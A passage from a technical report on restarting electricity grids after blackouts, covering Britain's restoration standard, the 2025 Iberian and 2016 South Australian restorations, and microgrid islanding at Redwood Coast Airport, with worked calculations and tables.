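The governor then opens the valves. When the turbine's output matches the new demand, frequency settles at a level fixed by the droop:

Δf = −R × f₀ × ΔP / P_rated = −0.05 × 50 × 10 / 100 = −0.25 Hz

The unit ends up at 49.75 Hz, but frequency dips lower on the way, and neither formula gives the lowest point. That depends on how quickly the turbine responds. A simple model treats the governor and turbine as a single lag of T seconds:

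T × d(ΔPₘ)/dt = −P_rated × Δf / (R × f₀) − ΔPₘ

where ΔPₘ is the rise in the turbine's output. Solving this together with the equation for the spinning mass gives the following results.

| Lag T | Lowest frequency | Time of lowest point | Largest block that keeps frequency above 49.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 49.65 Hz | 1.0 second | 14 MW |
| 2 seconds | 49.38 Hz | 1.6 seconds | 8 MW |

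The slower machine cannot take even 10 MW without the frequency leaving the range of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz that NESO uses for its data, although an operator who looked only at the droop would expect either machine to take 20 MW. Stations therefore have to declare the step they can manage.

The operator next raises the set point to bring frequency back to 50 Hz and waits for the machine to settle. The wait must suit both the power station and the switching crew. Members of the GC0186 working group noted that a station's rise in output must closely follow the demand the network companies connect, or in extreme cases the island could collapse. They worried that stations outside the restoration contracts would not know the switching times because they do not sign the plans.

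### Customers who have been without power for hours

A block that drew 10 MW the day before may draw more when power returns. Motors all start at once, and for the first few seconds the surge can be several times normal demand. Thermostats cause a longer-lasting excess. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 2 kW electric heater that normally runs a quarter of the time. About 250 heaters run at any moment and draw 500 kW. After several hours without power, every house is cold, all 1,000 heaters switch on together, and demand is 2,000 kW. Air conditioners and refrigerators do the same in summer.

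This is cold load pickup. For a 10 MW block in which such heaters normally account for 2 MW, demand on reconnection would be 8 + 8 = 16 MW. Engineers often assume that demand stays at that level until a time t₀ and then decays:

P(t) = P_normal + (P_initial − P_normal) × e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)

If t₀ is 30 minutes and τ is 60 minutes, the block still draws about 12 MW an hour and a half after reconnection. New blocks come online before demand from the earlier ones has settled. Six of these blocks, connected at ten-minute intervals, would draw about 93 MW just after the sixth is connected, almost the full capacity of the 100 MW unit. On an ordinary day they would draw 60 MW.

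The step is also larger. A block of 16 MW would take the faster machine in the table to about 49.4 Hz and the slower one to about 49.0 Hz. Operators can allow for this by starting with blocks half the size the unit could handle, or by asking the public to turn heaters off before power comes back.

Rooftop solar causes the opposite error. Suppose a block contains 4 MW of panels that were generating before the blackout. The inverters stay off until the voltage has been steady for a set time, so the operator sees 10 MW of demand at first and then 6 MW when the panels rejoin. Frequency rises, and a unit close to its minimum output may trip. According to a 2025 update to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2025/26* (2024), local generation of this kind is a main cause of unstable demand blocks. It can also make reactive power flow unpredictable. One possible answer is a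 policy of disconnecting or limiting such generation during a restart.

Nobody knows how large these effects would be across a country. NESO describes demand after a national blackout as under-researched and thinks much of the expected demand may never appear, for instance because factories stay shut. It has approved a project to estimate a correction factor for each region. Until those factors have been tested, connecting the first few blocks of demand on each island will be partly an experiment, which is a good reason to keep the blocks small.

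### Joining two islands

Before operators connect two live islands, they match voltage, frequency and phase across the open breaker. If the frequencies differ by Δf, the phase angle between the islands changes by 360 × Δf degrees per second. A difference of 0.1 Hz brings them into step once every ten seconds, and the angle moves 3.6° in the tenth of a second that a breaker may take to close. The voltage across the breaker at an angle θ is

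V_across = 2V × sin(θ/2)

The voltage across the open breaker is 17% of normal when the islands are 10° out of phase, but 100% at 60°. Closing the breaker at a large angle sends a very large current through both islands and can damage generator shafts. A check relay typically blocks the breaker unless the angle is within about 10°, the frequencies are within about 0.1 Hz and the voltages are within 5 to 10%. Operators bring the islands within those limits by adjusting the set point of a generator on one side, often by telephone. Only some substations have the instruments to synchronise islands, so planners choose the joining points in advance.

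After joining, the islands settle at a common frequency between their previous ones. Suppose one island has 400 MW of generators running at 50.1 Hz and the other has 100 MW at 49.9 Hz, all with 5% droop. The larger island changes its output by 160 MW for each hertz of frequency change, and the smaller one by 40 MW. They settle at 50.06 Hz, with 6.4 MW flowing to the smaller island. Operators have to check that the connecting line can carry this flow and the larger swings that follow joining. They must also leave only one station or control system in charge of correcting the frequency.

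The joined island is much stronger. Adding a 10 MW block of demand now lowers the settled frequency by 0.05 Hz, compared with 0.25 Hz when the 100 MW unit ran alone. However, a fault anywhere can now bring down everything operators have restored, so they usually wait until both islands are steady, with generation in reserve, before joining them.

Britain's rules set out in detail how a local plan forms the first island, but contain little about growing the islands into a network. NESO is writing seven regional restoration plans to fill this gap, and intended to finish them before December 2026. Each plan will list the region's stations, demand blocks and critical sites.

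The rules also differ on who may give orders. The Scottish transmission owners can switch circuits and instruct generators themselves while the local plans are running. National Grid Electricity Transmission has to refer far more decisions to NESO, which slows the work. GC0186 would let the company return circuits to service without asking NESO, although it does not want to instruct generators. One member of the working group objected that regional differences would remain, so a company that runs stations in several areas from one control room would have to follow different chains of command during a blackout. NESO's representative replied that full harmonisation would be complex and costly for little benefit. A restart without a working national control room requires this kind of authority, because a substation crew that needs permission for every switch cannot proceed if it cannot reach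 anyone to give it.

### Britain's restoration standard in numbers

Britain has never had a total shutdown, so NESO uses simulations to estimate how long a restart would take. Its model averages many simulated restarts with random failures. In December 2024 the average time to restore 60% of demand was 33.7 hours, longer than the 24 hours the standard allows. Full restoration took 97 hours in the model, within the five-day limit.

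A rough version of the calculation fits on a page. The 2026 planning assumptions put the first demand block at 2.5 hours, a further block every ten minutes, and 12 local plans in operation at once. If n is the number of plans, t₁ the time of the first block and Δt the interval between blocks, the number of blocks in 24 hours is

N = n × [1 + (24 − t₁) / Δt] = 12 × [1 + 21.5 / (1/6)] = 12 × 130 = 1,560

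If national demand is 45 GW, 60% is 27 GW, and the average block has to be 27,000 / 1,560, or about 17 MW. The table shows the effect of slower switching. NESO used 25 minutes before it sought faster switching, and the one-hour row is a guess at what crews might manage by hand.

| Time between blocks | Blocks in 24 hours | Average block needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,560 | 17 MW |
| 20 minutes | 780 | 35 MW |
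| 25 minutes | 624 | 43 MW |
| 60 minutes | 264 | 102 MW |

An average block of 17 MW is too much for the 100 MW unit in the earlier example to take in one step, but easy for an island of 1,000 MW, so the early blocks would have to be smaller and the later ones larger. At one block an hour, the average block would exceed that unit's entire output. NESO assumes that SCADA keeps working for at least 72 hours, so its results do not apply to a restart in which staff rely on telephones and vans.

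The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that generation is always ready for the next block, every plan starts on time and switching never pauses while islands join. It treats the country as one pool, but the standard applies to each region. A region with a quarter of national demand but only two of the 12 plans would need blocks averaging 26 MW. NESO describes its 12 plans as two per region, but seven regions would need 14, so at least one region must have fewer than two.

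### What a rejected block costs

NESO gives the first block of demand on an island a 5% chance of rejection, meaning that the demand differs so much from the estimate that the island trips. In the model, every unit connected to that island then shuts down. The risk falls as the island grows, because each new block is a smaller share of the total.

If a rejected block only had to be skipped, losing a steady 5% of blocks would raise the average block from 17 to 18 MW. An island's collapse is a much larger setback. With 12 islands and a 5% risk of collapse on each first block, the chance that all of them survive that step is 0.95¹², or 54%. At a 1% risk, it is 89%.

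Later blocks add to the danger. Suppose that the risk for the k-th block on an island is p/k, so that it falls from p to a tenth of p over the first ten blocks. The chance that all 12 islands survive those ten blocks is then

P = [(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × … × (1 − p/10)]¹²

This gives 17% when p is 5% and 70% when p is 1%. If an island collapses on its tenth block, four hours into the blackout, and takes two hours to rebuild, it would connect 109 blocks by the end of the day instead of 130. The customers in its first nine blocks would also lose power a second time.

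NESO's simulation shows large gains from faster and steadier switching. The last column below applies each reduction to the 33.7-hour average.

| Change from the old assumptions | Reduction in time to 60% | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| A block every 20 minutes instead of 25 | 9% | 30.7 hours |
| Rejection risk of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20 | 24% | 25.6 hours |
| A block every 10 minutes instead of 25 | 33% | 22.6 hours |

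Only the ten-minute interval brings the average below 24 hours by itself, to 22.6 hours. Because this is an average, some of the simulated restarts would still miss the target. NESO tested the changes separately, so the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the individual gains. NESO also counts on better preparation in its control room and on running the first plans in parallel.

### Whether Britain will meet the deadline

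NESO will probably be able to declare that it meets the standard on 31 December 2026, but it will base that declaration on a simulation and on promises about switching speed. In its January 2026 draft, NESO reported that every distribution company was confident of reaching the ten-minute interval. A timed exercise in which each company restores a series of blocks from a dead network would be stronger evidence than that confidence.

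The rule meant to secure that interval will miss the deadline NESO had planned to meet. The GC0186 timetable now sends the final report to Ofgem, the energy regulator, in May 2027. The proposal has also become weaker. Network companies found it hard to apply one switching time everywhere, so NESO's representative wants to drop the ten-minute figure from the rules and let each restoration plan set its own. That may be sensible, since a rural network with manual switches is slower than a city network with remote ones. But if the switching times in the plans average 20 minutes, the modelled time goes back to about 31 hours.

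Progress on rejected blocks is harder to judge. In the 2025 update to its earlier framework, NESO wrote that a risk of 1 in 100 would not be in place before the standard took effect. On the same page, it wrote that it aimed to reach that level by December 2026. The January 2026 draft still uses 1 in 20.

A UK government policy statement makes Ofgem responsible for monitoring the standard every year. Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (September 2026) found that NESO had fully delivered its objective for "Secure and Resilient Energy Systems". The grade covers the year to March 2026, which ended nine months before the deadline. Ofgem considered this objective less directly consequential for industry and consumers than most of the others. NESO planned a control-room exercise during 2026 to demonstrate 60% restoration in every region within 24 hours. Such an exercise can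 test decisions and procedures, but it simulates the breakers, generators and customer demand.

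## How restoration went in Spain, Portugal and South Australia

Spain and Portugal carried out a national restart on 28 April 2025, something Britain can only simulate. Their mainland grids had collapsed together at 12:33 Spanish time. All Iberian times below are in Spanish time, which is an hour ahead of Portugal. South Australia restarted its grid in September 2016 after a storm blacked out the whole state. In both cases, some of the units that should have started first failed, and operators relied on a live neighbouring grid.

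The Iberian collapse began with rising voltage in southern Spain. Generators disconnected to avoid damage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and triggered the next, and Spain lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in about 80 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, gives several causes: renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, some conventional plants controlled voltage poorly, and operators had to switch reactors by hand. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe.

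### Spain's first hours

Spain's restoration plans divide the mainland into seven zones, with hydroelectric stations that are required to start without power from the grid (black start). Accounts differ on what came first after the April 2025 blackout. CSN's *Informe resumen sobre los eventos y las actuaciones de las CCNN* (2026), a report by the Spanish nuclear regulator, describes powered islands that grew outward from hydroelectric stations. The expert panel's slides, in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), put the links to France and Morocco first and black start later, as a complement.

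The recorded times support the panel, although the gap was short. Most of them come from the Spanish government, which published an official inquiry in June 2025. At 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, voltage from France reached Hernani, near the western end of the border. Morocco energised its link at 13:04 and sent about 100 MW. The first customers, with 31 MW of demand around the border town of Irun, had power at 13:07. A second French line reached Vic, in Catalonia, at 13:35. Several hydroelectric stations had begun their black starts by about 13:30, according to *Raport z blackoutu w Hiszpanii i Portugalii*, a translation of ENTSO-E's timeline by the Polish engineering association SEP.

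Progress was then slow. The Moroccan link tripped at 14:34, and operators had to restart the southern island after an hour and a half of work. The first thermal power station synchronised at 15:14. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30. At about 17:00 Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, announced that parts of ten regions had electricity. Half an hour later, restored demand was only 12% of what the operator would have expected at that time of day.

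| Time | Demand restored | Share of expected demand | Power from France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | 31 MW | under 1% | 31 MW |
| 16:30 | 1,905 MW | 8% | 1,375 MW |
| 18:30 | 3,943 MW | 16% | 1,685 MW |
| 19:30 | 5,508 MW | 22% | 1,654 MW |
| 20:30 | 9,146 MW | 35% | 1,685 MW |
| 22:30 | 12,751 MW | 48% | 800 MW |
| 00:00 | 14,074 MW | 61% | 312 MW |
| 04:00 | 16,552 MW | 87% | 26 MW |
| 07:00 | 25,794 MW | 99.95% | 1,057 MW |

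At 16:30, power imported from France equalled 72% of the demand that Spain had restored. This fell to 18% by 20:30, and at 01:00 Spain was exporting a little power to France. These ratios are rough, because some of the French power ran equipment inside power stations and some may have flowed on to Portugal.

### Joining the islands

Red Eléctrica joined the Duero island, in the north-west, to the Basque island at 17:49. The Asturias–Cantabria island followed at 18:43. Between 19:32 and 19:53 operators connected the south, the centre and Catalonia, leaving most of the live network running as one system connected to France.

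The pace of reconnection tripled at about the same time, from an average of 1,200 MW an hour between 16:30 and 19:30 to 3,600 MW in the following hour. Much of the increase was probably because a larger island can take larger blocks of demand. More power stations were also coming online, with 13 thermal units running by 21:20 and 31 by 03:09, and falling solar output made the islands easier to balance.

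Red Eléctrica restarted automatic generation control, with a single participant, only at 00:06, when about 60% of demand already had power. Until then, governors and operators' instructions had balanced supply and demand, while the French grid held the frequency steady.

Every transmission substation was live by about 04:00, but 13% of expected demand was still without power. La Moncloa separates three events at each location: the substation regains voltage, the operator releases a certain amount of capacity there, and the distribution company connects customers up to that amount. Published durations differ partly because they refer to different events. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) gives about 17 hours for restoring the last supplies. La Moncloa's figures give 18.5 hours for 99.95% of demand and 26 hours for the last customers.

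The percentage of demand restored also rose partly because expected demand fell overnight, from about 26,600 MW at 22:30 to 19,000 MW at 04:00. By 04:00 operators had restored 87% of the demand expected at that hour, which was equal to 62% of the demand expected at 22:30.

Spain restored 60% of demand in about eleven and a half hours, less than half the time Britain's standard allows. The comparison favours Spain, because it had help from France and Britain's standard requires 60% in every region.

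### Portugal's two starting stations

Portugal began restoring its grid alone. At 12:35, its transmission operator, REN, asked the Castelo do Bode hydroelectric station to start, and at 12:43 it asked the Tapada do Outeiro gas-fired station to do the same. Castelo do Bode had energised a 220,000-volt substation by 12:45.

REN nevertheless did not establish its two restoration islands until 16:11 and 17:26. Tapada do Outeiro is a combined-cycle plant, a type that normally takes hours to start, and an island also needs lines, transformers and customers before it is useful. If 16:11 marks the first demand block, Portugal took over an hour longer to reach it than the two and a half hours British planners assume, and the speed of the hydroelectric unit made little difference to the delay.

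Once operators had joined the Duero and Basque islands, voltage from France could reach Aldeadávila, a Spanish substation near the Portuguese border. At 18:36 Red Eléctrica used it to energise a 220,000-volt line into Portugal, which connected REN to the frequency of the European grid. Six more lines were live by 22:33. A faulty breaker at Cartelle, in Galicia, delayed another line from 21:39 until 02:37. REN had restored its whole transmission grid by 00:22, just under six hours after the first connection.

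Portugal's restart is therefore the best evidence from that day that a national grid can begin restoring power with its own generating units. Both of its starting stations worked, and its islands were growing before Spain could help. The restart does not show how long REN would have needed to finish alone.

### Where bottom-up restoration failed

Bottom-up attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante (the Mediterranean coast around Valencia), Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine's account of the final report. Operators had to energise these areas from neighbouring zones. The areas fall within five of Spain's seven restoration zones. Only the other two zones, Aragon–Catalonia and Duero–France, had early access to French power.

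A zone could still have an island after a failure in part of it. La Moncloa lists Galicia and Asturias–Cantabria among the areas where hydroelectric stations created islands. Some attempts may have succeeded on a second try, or in only part of the region.

Records from Spain's nuclear stations show how unstable the early islands were. All seven reactors, at five sites, lost outside power. Four had been running and shut down automatically, and diesel generators supplied the safety equipment at every site. One diesel at Trillo failed to start, but a backup took over. The table gives CSN's record of the outside supply and the length of each site's declared emergency.

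| Station | Region | Outside supply during recovery | Length of emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandellós II | Catalonia | No repeated loss recorded | 4.8 hours |
| Ascó | Catalonia | No repeated loss recorded | 5.2 hours |
| Almaraz | Extremadura | Lost its first hydroelectric supply at 13:55; a second station replaced it between 14:35 and 17:20 | 11.7 hours |
| Trillo | Castile–La Mancha | Regained supply at 14:03, then lost it four times before 20:28 | 13.8 hours |
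| Cofrentes | Valencia | Lost one of two hydroelectric supplies at 15:28; a substation replaced it at 15:56 | 14.8 hours |

According to La Moncloa's chronology, all the nuclear stations had confirmed a secure outside supply by 14:46, but Trillo had no lasting supply until 20:28. The two Catalan nuclear sites, in a zone with French support, ended their emergencies in about five hours. Catalonia also has large hydroelectric stations on the Ebro, so the French link may not be the only reason these sites recovered faster.

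CSN found that operators had to repeat restoration steps many times. It blames the written procedures, which assumed that a station had lost its supply in a local failure, with most of the grid still live. But in a total blackout, the hydroelectric station at the other end of the cranking path was part of a small, unsteady island.

### Four obstacles and the proposed remedies

The expert panel identified four main obstacles, the first of which was the starting units. La Moncloa found that several Spanish stations required to start without outside power could not provide a stable supply. They joined the restoration only after voltage arrived from another island, usually one connected to a foreign grid, and this delayed rebuilding the high-voltage network. The government removed the stations' names and faults from the published version, so outsiders cannot tell whether starters, governors or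 switching failed.

The panel recommends regular testing that includes island operation. The government also wants penalties for stations that fail to deliver the service, and new rules that let other technologies provide it. Penalties would give owners a reason to look for faults before a blackout, but some faults would show up only in an island test.

Voice communications were another weakness. Red Eléctrica's and REN's systems kept working, but those of distribution companies and generators failed in places. Control rooms struggled to reach crews in the field, and Red Eléctrica sometimes struggled to reach the distributors' control rooms. At Almaraz, the resident nuclear inspector did not have normal telephone contact with CSN's emergency room until 21:35. Three of the five nuclear sites had trouble locating relief staff. At about 22:00 the inspector at Trillo drove to Guadalajara to contact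 the government's office there.

Several distribution companies also could not operate substation breakers remotely, even after the substations had voltage and Red Eléctrica had given permission to connect customers. They had to send crews, which took longest in rural areas, where substations are far apart. Losing telephones and remote control together is worse than losing either alone, because crews sent to substations still need a way to receive instructions.

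The panel recommends that grid operators and important generators have voice and data links that last at least 24 hours and do not depend on public networks. That would have covered nearly all of the Iberian restoration, but Britain requires 72 hours. La Moncloa's report proposes requiring critical operators to keep backup equipment such as satellite telephones, and including better telecommunications and remote control in distributors' investment plans.

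Uncontrolled solar output made islands hard to keep stable. The blackout began early on a sunny afternoon, so rooftop panels could rejoin soon after a line became live and push up the frequency of a small island. Red Eléctrica could limit larger renewable plants, and kept its restriction in place until 07:03 the next morning, but it could not limit most household systems. It is unclear how many islands collapsed for this reason. CSN attributes the repeated losses at the nuclear stations to an unstable grid but does not name solar as the cause.

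The panel wants clear rules for when small solar systems may reconnect during a restoration. It also warns against energising lines with a lot of solar too early. The simplest precaution is to begin with areas that have little solar, or to wait until the island is large enough to absorb the solar output. Waiting for dark would also work, but customers on the solar-heavy lines would be without power for several hours.

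The last obstacle, poor visibility of small generators, made that precaution harder to apply. Neither transmission nor distribution operators monitored most systems below 1 MW. Before the blackout they saw only an area's net demand, so they could not tell how much solar power the area was producing. The panel recommends live information on power flows and small generators down to individual feeders, the lines that supply a neighbourhood. The necessary monitoring will take years to install everywhere. Until then, estimates based on registered solar capacity and the weather could at least help operators choose the first demand blocks.

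The panel also recommends that transmission operators, distributors and large users hold joint exercises at least every three years. These should cover who controls the frequency of each island, how fast customers are reconnected, and how islands are joined. In April 2026 Red Eléctrica (2026) said many of the inquiries' measures were already in operation, and gave a new voltage-control service as its example. That service should make a similar collapse less likely, but it does little to help the stations that could not start.

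### South Australia, September 2016

On 28 September 2016 a storm with winds of up to 260 km/h brought down three transmission lines in South Australia. According to SBS's *SA's blackout*, nine wind farms then switched off because of their control settings. The Heywood link from neighbouring Victoria picked up the missing power, overloaded and tripped. The whole state, which had been using about 1,800 MW, lost power at 16:18.

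AEMO, the operator of the eastern Australian grid, planned to restart South Australia's grid using one of its two contracted black-start units in the state and power from Victoria over the Heywood link. The units, at the gas-fired Quarantine and Mintaro power stations, had passed tests earlier that year, but separate faults caused problems at both, AEMO reported.

At Quarantine, a small turbine was supposed to start a much larger one. The small turbine ran, but a breaker tripped on the inrush current when operators energised the larger unit's transformer. An earlier successful test had used a different switching sequence, so it had not shown that the unit would work with the one operators used in the emergency. At Mintaro, the emergency diesel generator failed soon after it started. The Australian Energy Regulator notes that AEMO did not call on Mintaro that day and would not have done so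 in any case, so the Quarantine fault mattered more to the restoration.

Operators used the Heywood link to restore power instead. The first customers had power at about 19:00, and by 20:30 operators had restored 40% of the demand that the damaged network could serve. By around midnight they had restored 80 to 90% of the state's demand, which was all they could at that stage. The remaining customers, mostly in the north, had to wait until power could be routed around the fallen lines, which for some took until 11 October. The AER found no breach of the rules in the restoration itself.

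After about four hours, Spain's operators had restored 1,900 MW and South Australia's roughly 600 MW. South Australia's restoration was much faster in percentage terms because its grid is far smaller.

### What this means for an area with no live neighbour

Without power from Victoria, South Australia would have had no working source until somebody repaired or bypassed the fault at Quarantine. Spain would have depended on hydroelectric islands if France had not supplied power, and those islands kept collapsing in several regions. Neither grid would necessarily have stayed dark, since crews could have kept trying, but outside power reached Spain before anyone could learn how many attempts the failed regions needed. Operators in an area with no live neighbour should expect some of their first attempts to fail, and they need enough fuel, battery charge and stored energy in their breakers to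 try again.

Larger links to France would not necessarily have shortened the Spanish blackout, because imports from France peaked at about 1,700 MW, well below the roughly 2,800 MW that the existing links can normally carry. Spain seems to have benefited most from a stable voltage and frequency to build on, which a fairly small link can supply. The Moroccan link provided only 100 MW but kept the southern island stable for much of the day.

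Britain has less reason to rely on its own links for a restart, because they are all HVDC. Spain restarted over alternating-current lines, and its HVDC link to France began carrying power only at 15:59, more than three hours after the first of those lines was live. The Iberian restoration therefore did not test whether an HVDC converter can restart a dead national grid.

Two blackouts are also too few to give a failure rate for black-start units. Of the four starting stations named in Portugal and South Australia, two worked and two failed. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 7% to 93%. NESO's assumed rate of 2% is below that range, but the sample is not random, since engineers study these cases partly because things went wrong. Data from Spain could give a much better estimate if its government published how many stations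 had a duty to start, how many tried, and why any failed.

Conditions in Iberia were also favourable, with mild weather and no storm damage to the lines. In winter, electric heating would have raised demand, and a drought could have left the hydroelectric stations short of water. South Australia had storm damage, but its system was small and connected to a strong neighbouring grid.

Both restorations also had working control rooms. Red Eléctrica, REN and AEMO could all see at least part of their networks and direct the work throughout. The Spanish distribution crews who drove to substations came closest to working without central control, but they were following a plan that control room operators were still adjusting as islands failed and outside power arrived.

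## Separating a microgrid from the grid and keeping it running

If a microgrid separates from the grid before a blackout reaches it, its customers can avoid most of the restoration process. To separate and keep running, the microgrid needs a switch at its boundary, a power source inside that can set voltage and frequency, and enough energy to outlast the outage.

A microgrid at Redwood Coast Airport in northern California has an unusually detailed public record. *Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid* (Zoellick, Carter and Lehman, 2026) describes its design, its tests and 74 separations from the grid between July 2022 and August 2025. The microgrid serves 19 customers at the end of a 12,000-volt distribution circuit, including the airport and a Coast Guard air station that covers 250 miles of coast. The customers together draw about 175 kW on average and 330 kW at peak. Pacific Gas and Electric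 (PG&E), the local utility, owns the wires, and the Redwood Coast Energy Authority, a public electricity supplier, owns the battery.

| Equipment | Job |
|---|---|
| Recloser (an automatic high-voltage switch) on a pole | Separates the circuit from the grid |
| Battery, 2,300 kW and 8,870 kWh | Sets voltage and frequency when the circuit is alone |
| Solar array, 2,200 kW | Charges the battery directly |
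| Solar array, 300 kW, grid-following | Feeds the circuit |
| Two older diesel generators, 175 kW and 150 kW | Supply the airport terminal and the air station if the microgrid fails |

### Why ordinary generators must disconnect

When a circuit loses its grid supply, the solar panels and small generators on it may still be running. If their output roughly matches demand, they can keep the circuit live as an unplanned island. This endangers repair crews, and it may damage customers' equipment because nobody is controlling voltage or frequency. The utility's reclosers, which close again automatically a few seconds after a fault in case it has cleared, could also reconnect the island while it is out of phase with the grid. An island running 0.5 Hz away from the grid's frequency drifts half a cycle out of phase, the worst case, in one second.

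IEEE 1547-2018, the main American standard for connecting small generators, therefore requires each generator to detect an unplanned island and stop supplying it within two seconds. The simplest method is to watch the voltage and frequency. This works poorly when generation and demand are close. If an inverter delivers constant power and the demand behaves like a simple resistance, the voltage settles at

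V_island / V_normal = √(P_gen / P_load)

An inverter that trips when voltage falls below 88% or rises above 110% of normal would fail to detect any island in which generation was between 77% and 121% of demand. Monitoring frequency as well narrows this range, because a mismatch in reactive power shifts the frequency, but some islands would still go undetected.

Many inverters therefore also test the grid by pushing their frequency slightly away from the measured value. On a large grid, this has no effect. In a small island, the frequency moves and the inverter pushes it further in the same direction until, within a second or so, the frequency passes the inverter's limit and the inverter shuts off. Alternatively, the utility's switch can send a signal to the generators when it opens. This works at any balance of generation and demand, but it needs a communication link to every generator.

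A microgrid has to detect the loss of the grid even faster than this, and it can separate when it doesn't need to. The Redwood controls react to brief voltage dips caused by faults elsewhere. From March to August 2025, over 60% of the circuit's separations were responses to disturbances that would not have cut it off, although a faulty piece of PG&E equipment nearby may have triggered some of them. Waiting longer would avoid needless separations, but the voltage might collapse before the microgrid separated.

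### How the rules allow a planned island

IEEE 1547 allows microgrids despite the two-second rule because it treats an intentional island differently from an accidental one. The utility approves an intentional island's boundary and sources in advance. Once the boundary switch is open, generators inside the island can no longer energise the dead network outside, so they may keep running with settings suited to a small grid.

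The ordinary solar inverters inside the microgrid can keep running without permission from a controller, because the battery supplies a steady voltage that they follow as they would follow the grid's. The small changes these inverters try to make to the frequency must not be able to shift the battery's frequency, which is one reason to make the grid-forming source much larger than the inverters that follow it.

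The standard covers any intentional island that includes part of the utility's network. If a network is entirely behind one customer's meter, the standard covers only its behaviour at the connection point, according to NRECA (2018), the association of American rural electric cooperatives. The Redwood microgrid is covered because it uses PG&E's lines to reach its customers. NLR's *Additional Topics* calls such a network a utility microgrid and says the special requirements apply only while it is isolated. Otherwise, its generators follow the ordinary rules.

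IEEE 1547 governs a microgrid's effect on the utility's network. It distinguishes scheduled islands, which an operator starts at a chosen time, from unscheduled ones, which form when equipment reacts to abnormal voltage or frequency. A companion standard, IEEE 2030.7, requires a microgrid controller to dispatch the sources and manage four transitions: planned separation, unplanned separation, reconnection and black start. It lets designers choose how the controller carries out each transition.

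The utility must still be able to shut down an island. *Redwood Coast Airport Renewable Energy Microgrid* (2020), a presentation from the California regulator, CPUC, describes a microgrid in which PG&E, the utility, controls the isolated circuit, while the energy authority controls the battery, cuts back solar output and sheds the car-charging load. PG&E can also open the battery's breaker and lock it open. If a car hits a pole inside the microgrid, the relay at the boundary locks the recloser open and trips the battery's breaker, so that the battery cannot energise a fallen wire.

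### A seamless handover and a dark one

In a seamless handover, the battery is already synchronized with the grid when the grid's voltage starts to fall. The boundary relay detects the drop and opens the recloser. The battery's inverter continues the AC cycle from the point the grid had reached, and customers see at most a flicker.

The Redwood battery's grid connection limits allow it to be charging at 1,450 kW when the grid fails. If the circuit is drawing 175 kW, the battery has to switch almost at once from charging to supplying that load, a change of 1,625 kW. An inverter can do this within milliseconds, whereas a diesel engine would have to start first. The recloser also has to open quickly, because until it does, the inverter has to support the voltage of the failed grid as well.

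The alternative is break-before-make, in which the controls disconnect the circuit from the grid, let it go dark, and then connect the battery. Computers restart, motors stop, and grid-following solar panels drop out until the voltage has been steady for a while, but the timing is much less critical.

Engineers tried both methods on the live circuit in early 2022. The two break-before-make tests passed on the first day. A planned seamless handover failed once that day before passing, and the automatic, unplanned version failed on 26 January and 10 February before it succeeded. These few attempts are consistent with break-before-make being easier, and it may be the better choice where customers can tolerate a short interruption.

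### Restarting from dark

If a seamless handover fails, the microgrid must black-start itself. The boundary switch stays open, and the battery raises the voltage gradually from zero to avoid inrush current.

The Redwood engineers found another reason to restart this way. In one test, customers were cut off to protect the battery and then suddenly reconnected. The test failed three times because the voltage between the wires and the ground rose too high. It passed after the engineers changed the sequence to a black start with a gradual rise in voltage.

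The wiring caused this, because PG&E's circuit is connected to earth at the substation and only the three live wires run to the airport. When the recloser opens, the microgrid loses that connection. The battery can keep the three voltages equal to one another while they drift relative to earth. A fault between one wire and earth can then raise the other two to √3 times their normal voltage to earth, an increase of 73%.

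A grounding transformer inside the boundary, connected as soon as the island forms, would fix the problem. Zoellick and colleagues recommend one for future microgrids of this type, but Redwood will not get one, and its owner accepts that a few separations will fail.

### Two islands: Czechia in 2025 and Redwood in 2022

A microgrid's designers choose how much generation to include, while an accidental island has only what happens to be running inside it. On 4 July 2025, part of the Czech grid separated with far too little generation. The ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), a European inquiry, reconstructs the event.

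At 11:51 a wire broke on a 400,000-volt line carrying about 1,200 MW. Several nearby power stations measured a frequency change of more than 0.2 Hz and switched to island control within seconds, although they were still connected to the European grid. Ledvice 6, a coal-fired unit, then lost its entire output of 292 MW because a steam valve stuck. The remaining connections overloaded. At 11:59:44 an operator disconnected one overloaded line, and within four seconds protection relays opened the last two connections.

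The new island was short of about 1,800 MW of generation. Total demand lost in the incident was about 2,300 MW, so local generation was covering only around a fifth of it. Frequency fell at up to 3.5 Hz per second, and the island collapsed within 780 milliseconds. About a million connection points, a sixth of the country's total, lost power, according to *Czech Republic without power* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

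Relays should have cut demand in six steps as frequency fell. The frequency passed all six thresholds in 300 milliseconds, with only 20 milliseconds between two of them. The panel's factual report is inconsistent about whether every step acted. Distribution companies' data indicate that they all did, but the panel interprets the frequency trace as showing that there was not enough time. The relays disconnected 766 MW, which would still have left a gap of more than 1,000 MW. The final report, which ENTSO-E published later, also concludes that the imbalance was too large for the relays to stop the fall.

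Three coal units disconnected from the grid and kept supplying their own equipment. Operators reconnected all three within two hours. Most of the Czech grid was still live, so they restored the blacked-out area from the live part and had reconnected all customers by 17:35.

The Redwood microgrid had its hardest test on 20 December 2022, when a magnitude 6.4 earthquake cut power to more than 70,000 customers in the county. The microgrid separated from the grid automatically and powered its circuit for nearly 15 of the outage's nearly 16 hours. Redwood Coast Energy Authority's *Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid* reports that the battery was only partly charged when the outage began. The solar panels were little help because it was a rainy day near the winter solstice.

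Customers used 2,825 kWh during that month's separations, which lasted 18 hours in total, for an average of 157 kW. At that rate, they would have used about 2,400 kWh during the earthquake outage.

| | Czech island | Redwood microgrid |
|---|---|---|
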